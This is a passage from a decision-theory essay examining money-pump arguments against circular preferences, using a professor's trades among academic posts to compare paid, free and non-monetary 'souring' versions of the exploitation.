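After a paid round, the dean has $60 and has given up nothing. But in the free series that leaves Mr. S. with B, the department head has exchanged a full professor at $5,000 for an associate professor at $5,500, so the department pays $500 more a year for someone of lower rank. The head may have reasons to want this, but the series doesn't guarantee that he gains. Gustafsson makes the same point about free swaps across a preferential gap, which may leave the trader with something he values less.

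A fee does not guarantee that the trader gains either. In 2002, John Cantwell described a series that does not rely on backward induction to make an agent with circular preferences pay. Gustafsson calls it the Three-Way Money Pump. Suppose Mr. S. starts as a full professor and the fee is always $20. He first chooses one of three branches, and each leads to one more choice.

| Branch | Final choice | He takes | Where he could have had it without the fee | The head's result |
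|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A− or B | A− | Third branch | Gains $20 |
| Second | B− or C | B− | First branch | Gains $20, but pays $500 more a year |
| Third | C− or A | C− | Second branch | Gains $20, but pays $1,000 more a year |

The head cannot predict which branch Mr. S. will choose. Mr. S.'s preferences among the three soured posts are also cyclic, so he has no favourite.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz conclude that there is no clear sense in which such an agent is exploited. In the original money pump, the agent pays for something that was available for free and that the agent already had. The series separates these two features, and only paying for something one already had gives the trader something for nothing.

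If the head drops the fees, Mr. S. takes A, B or C instead of A−, B− or C−. He still fails the wide test on every branch, but he fails the narrow test only on the second branch, where he gives up A for B. The fees made every branch look foolish even without appeal to his cyclic preferences, because each branch led to a post he could have had for $20 less.

The trader's profit does not obviously matter to the agent's rationality. Gustafsson says that money-pump arguments are not about the bad effects of certain preferences. He considers the suggestion that competition among exploiters would drive down their prices, and replies that the victims would still lose their money. If the argument depended on someone making a good profit, competition would weaken it. The trader's gain is better understood as a sign that the agent has given something up and received nothing it values in return.

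The payment can even give the agent a reason to refuse the last trade. Gustafsson considers someone with an overriding preference not to be money pumped. At the last offer in the standard series, this person would keep B, because taking A− would complete the exploitation. Gustafsson replies that the loss of A is by then a sunk cost. A series without a payment involves no exploitation of this kind for the person to dislike. Mr. S. could instead dislike giving up a post he once had, but the same reply would apply.

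### Recognising the loss from outside

After a round with the dean, the victim has $60 less in savings. To call this a loss, we need to assume only that he prefers having more money. Dougherty describes the standard argument as leading to deals that leave someone financially worse off and "better off in no respect". We can see this without comparing the prestige of a professorship with its salary.

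The accountant cannot recognise the loss in this way when no payment is made. When Mr. S. moves from A to B, his rank falls but he earns $500 more a year. Whether he has lost overall depends on how he weighs rank against salary.

Watching him trade may even mislead her. In the free series that offers C and then B, a myopic Mr. S. trades A for C and then C for B. If she assumes that his preferences are transitive, she will conclude that he prefers B to A and has made two improvements. To discover the loss, she has to offer him A for B and see him accept, which returns him to the post he started with.

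This difference matters less if rationality is about a person's own preferences. The woman who gives away her fortune shows that not everyone counts a missing $60 as a loss. In both cases the accountant assumes something about Mr. S.'s preferences, and she may just be more confident that he likes money than that he likes rank.

The payment still matters when the argument is meant to persuade people who think circular preferences can be rational. Nobody in the dispute wants Mr. S. to give up his preference for more money, but his preference for A over B is part of the circle and might be the one to revise.

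### Losing a Saturday

Taking money is only one way to sour an option. Suppose that, instead of asking for money, the head begins the Upfront Money Pump by offering to let Mr. S. keep his professorship if he spends a Saturday sorting files that nobody needs. Mr. S. values his free time, but he would rather be a full professor who has lost a Saturday than an associate professor. He works out by backward induction that if he refuses, he will take B at the next offer. He therefore agrees to sort the files, although he could have kept both A and his Saturday by refusing every offer.

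| | Fee to the head | Wasted Saturday | Free swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final holding | A, with $20 less | A, with a Saturday less | B |
| Is it a souring of what he could have kept? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the head certain to gain? | Yes | No | No |
| Can a longer series increase the loss? | Yes | Yes | No, because he ends with A, B or C |
| Which preference makes it a loss? | More money over less | More free time over less | A over B |

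The answers about a longer series assume that his preferences among the posts stay the same when he has to give up a few more cents or minutes.

A souring without money therefore restores everything the free version lacks except the trader's profit. The loss can grow, and people can recognise it without knowing how Mr. S. ranks the posts. Andreou's principle about single respects forbids it, and the Uncovered-Choice Rule excludes it.

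This case casts some doubt on Gustafsson's remark about a free lunch. The head gains nothing from the sorted files, yet accepting his offer seems as foolish as paying him $20. The Principle of Unexploitability supports this judgment. It applies only when someone makes offers that the agent could have refused, but that person need not gain from them. Gustafsson describes it as a principle against paying in any currency one cares about, so it covers Mr. S.'s loss of his Saturday even if nobody gained from it.

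According to Rabinowicz, such arguments confront someone with a decision problem in which she acts to her "guaranteed disadvantage", and the clever bookie who exploits her is a dramatic way to present this. His description also fits the wasted day, since losing a Saturday for nothing is plainly a disadvantage. Whether ending with B is also a disadvantage depends on whether one of her circular preferences is enough to make it one.

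Preferential gaps are different, because free swaps across a gap can leave someone with a worse version of what they started with (a souring), as happens to Chang's tea drinker. Everyone can agree that she has lost something, even though she paid nothing.

### Defenders who accept the free ending

Some defenders of circular preferences allow endings like B. *Dominance in Decision Theory*, a thesis from the Australian National University, accepts such endings. Andreou also allows people to settle for one option in a circle although they prefer another. Ahmed's rule of self-regulation forbids Mr. S. from ending with A− but lets him exchange A for B.

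Mr. S. can defend ending up with B in the same way. He prefers A to B, but if he had kept A, he would have preferred C, and if he had taken C, he would have preferred B. He expected from the start to prefer another option to whatever he ended up with, so learning that this option is A gives him no new reason to think that the circle was a mistake.

A critic can reply that Mr. S. did more than settle for one of three posts. He had A, knew what the head would offer, and still exchanged it for something he likes less. This is true, and it explains why the narrow test seems more demanding than the observation that he always prefers something else. But Mr. S. can explain the exchange. In the series that offers B and then C, he expected to take C if he refused B, and he prefers B to C.

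Mr. S. has no comparable defence of A−, which is worse than A in one respect and better in none. Someone who wants to defend his preferences must therefore argue, as Ahmed does, that he could rationally have refused to pay, or else argue that violating the Principle of Unexploitability does not discredit those preferences. In the free version, the defender can concede that Mr. S. would rationally end with B. The critic then has to explain what is wrong with ending with B, and pointing out that Mr. S. prefers A is not enough.
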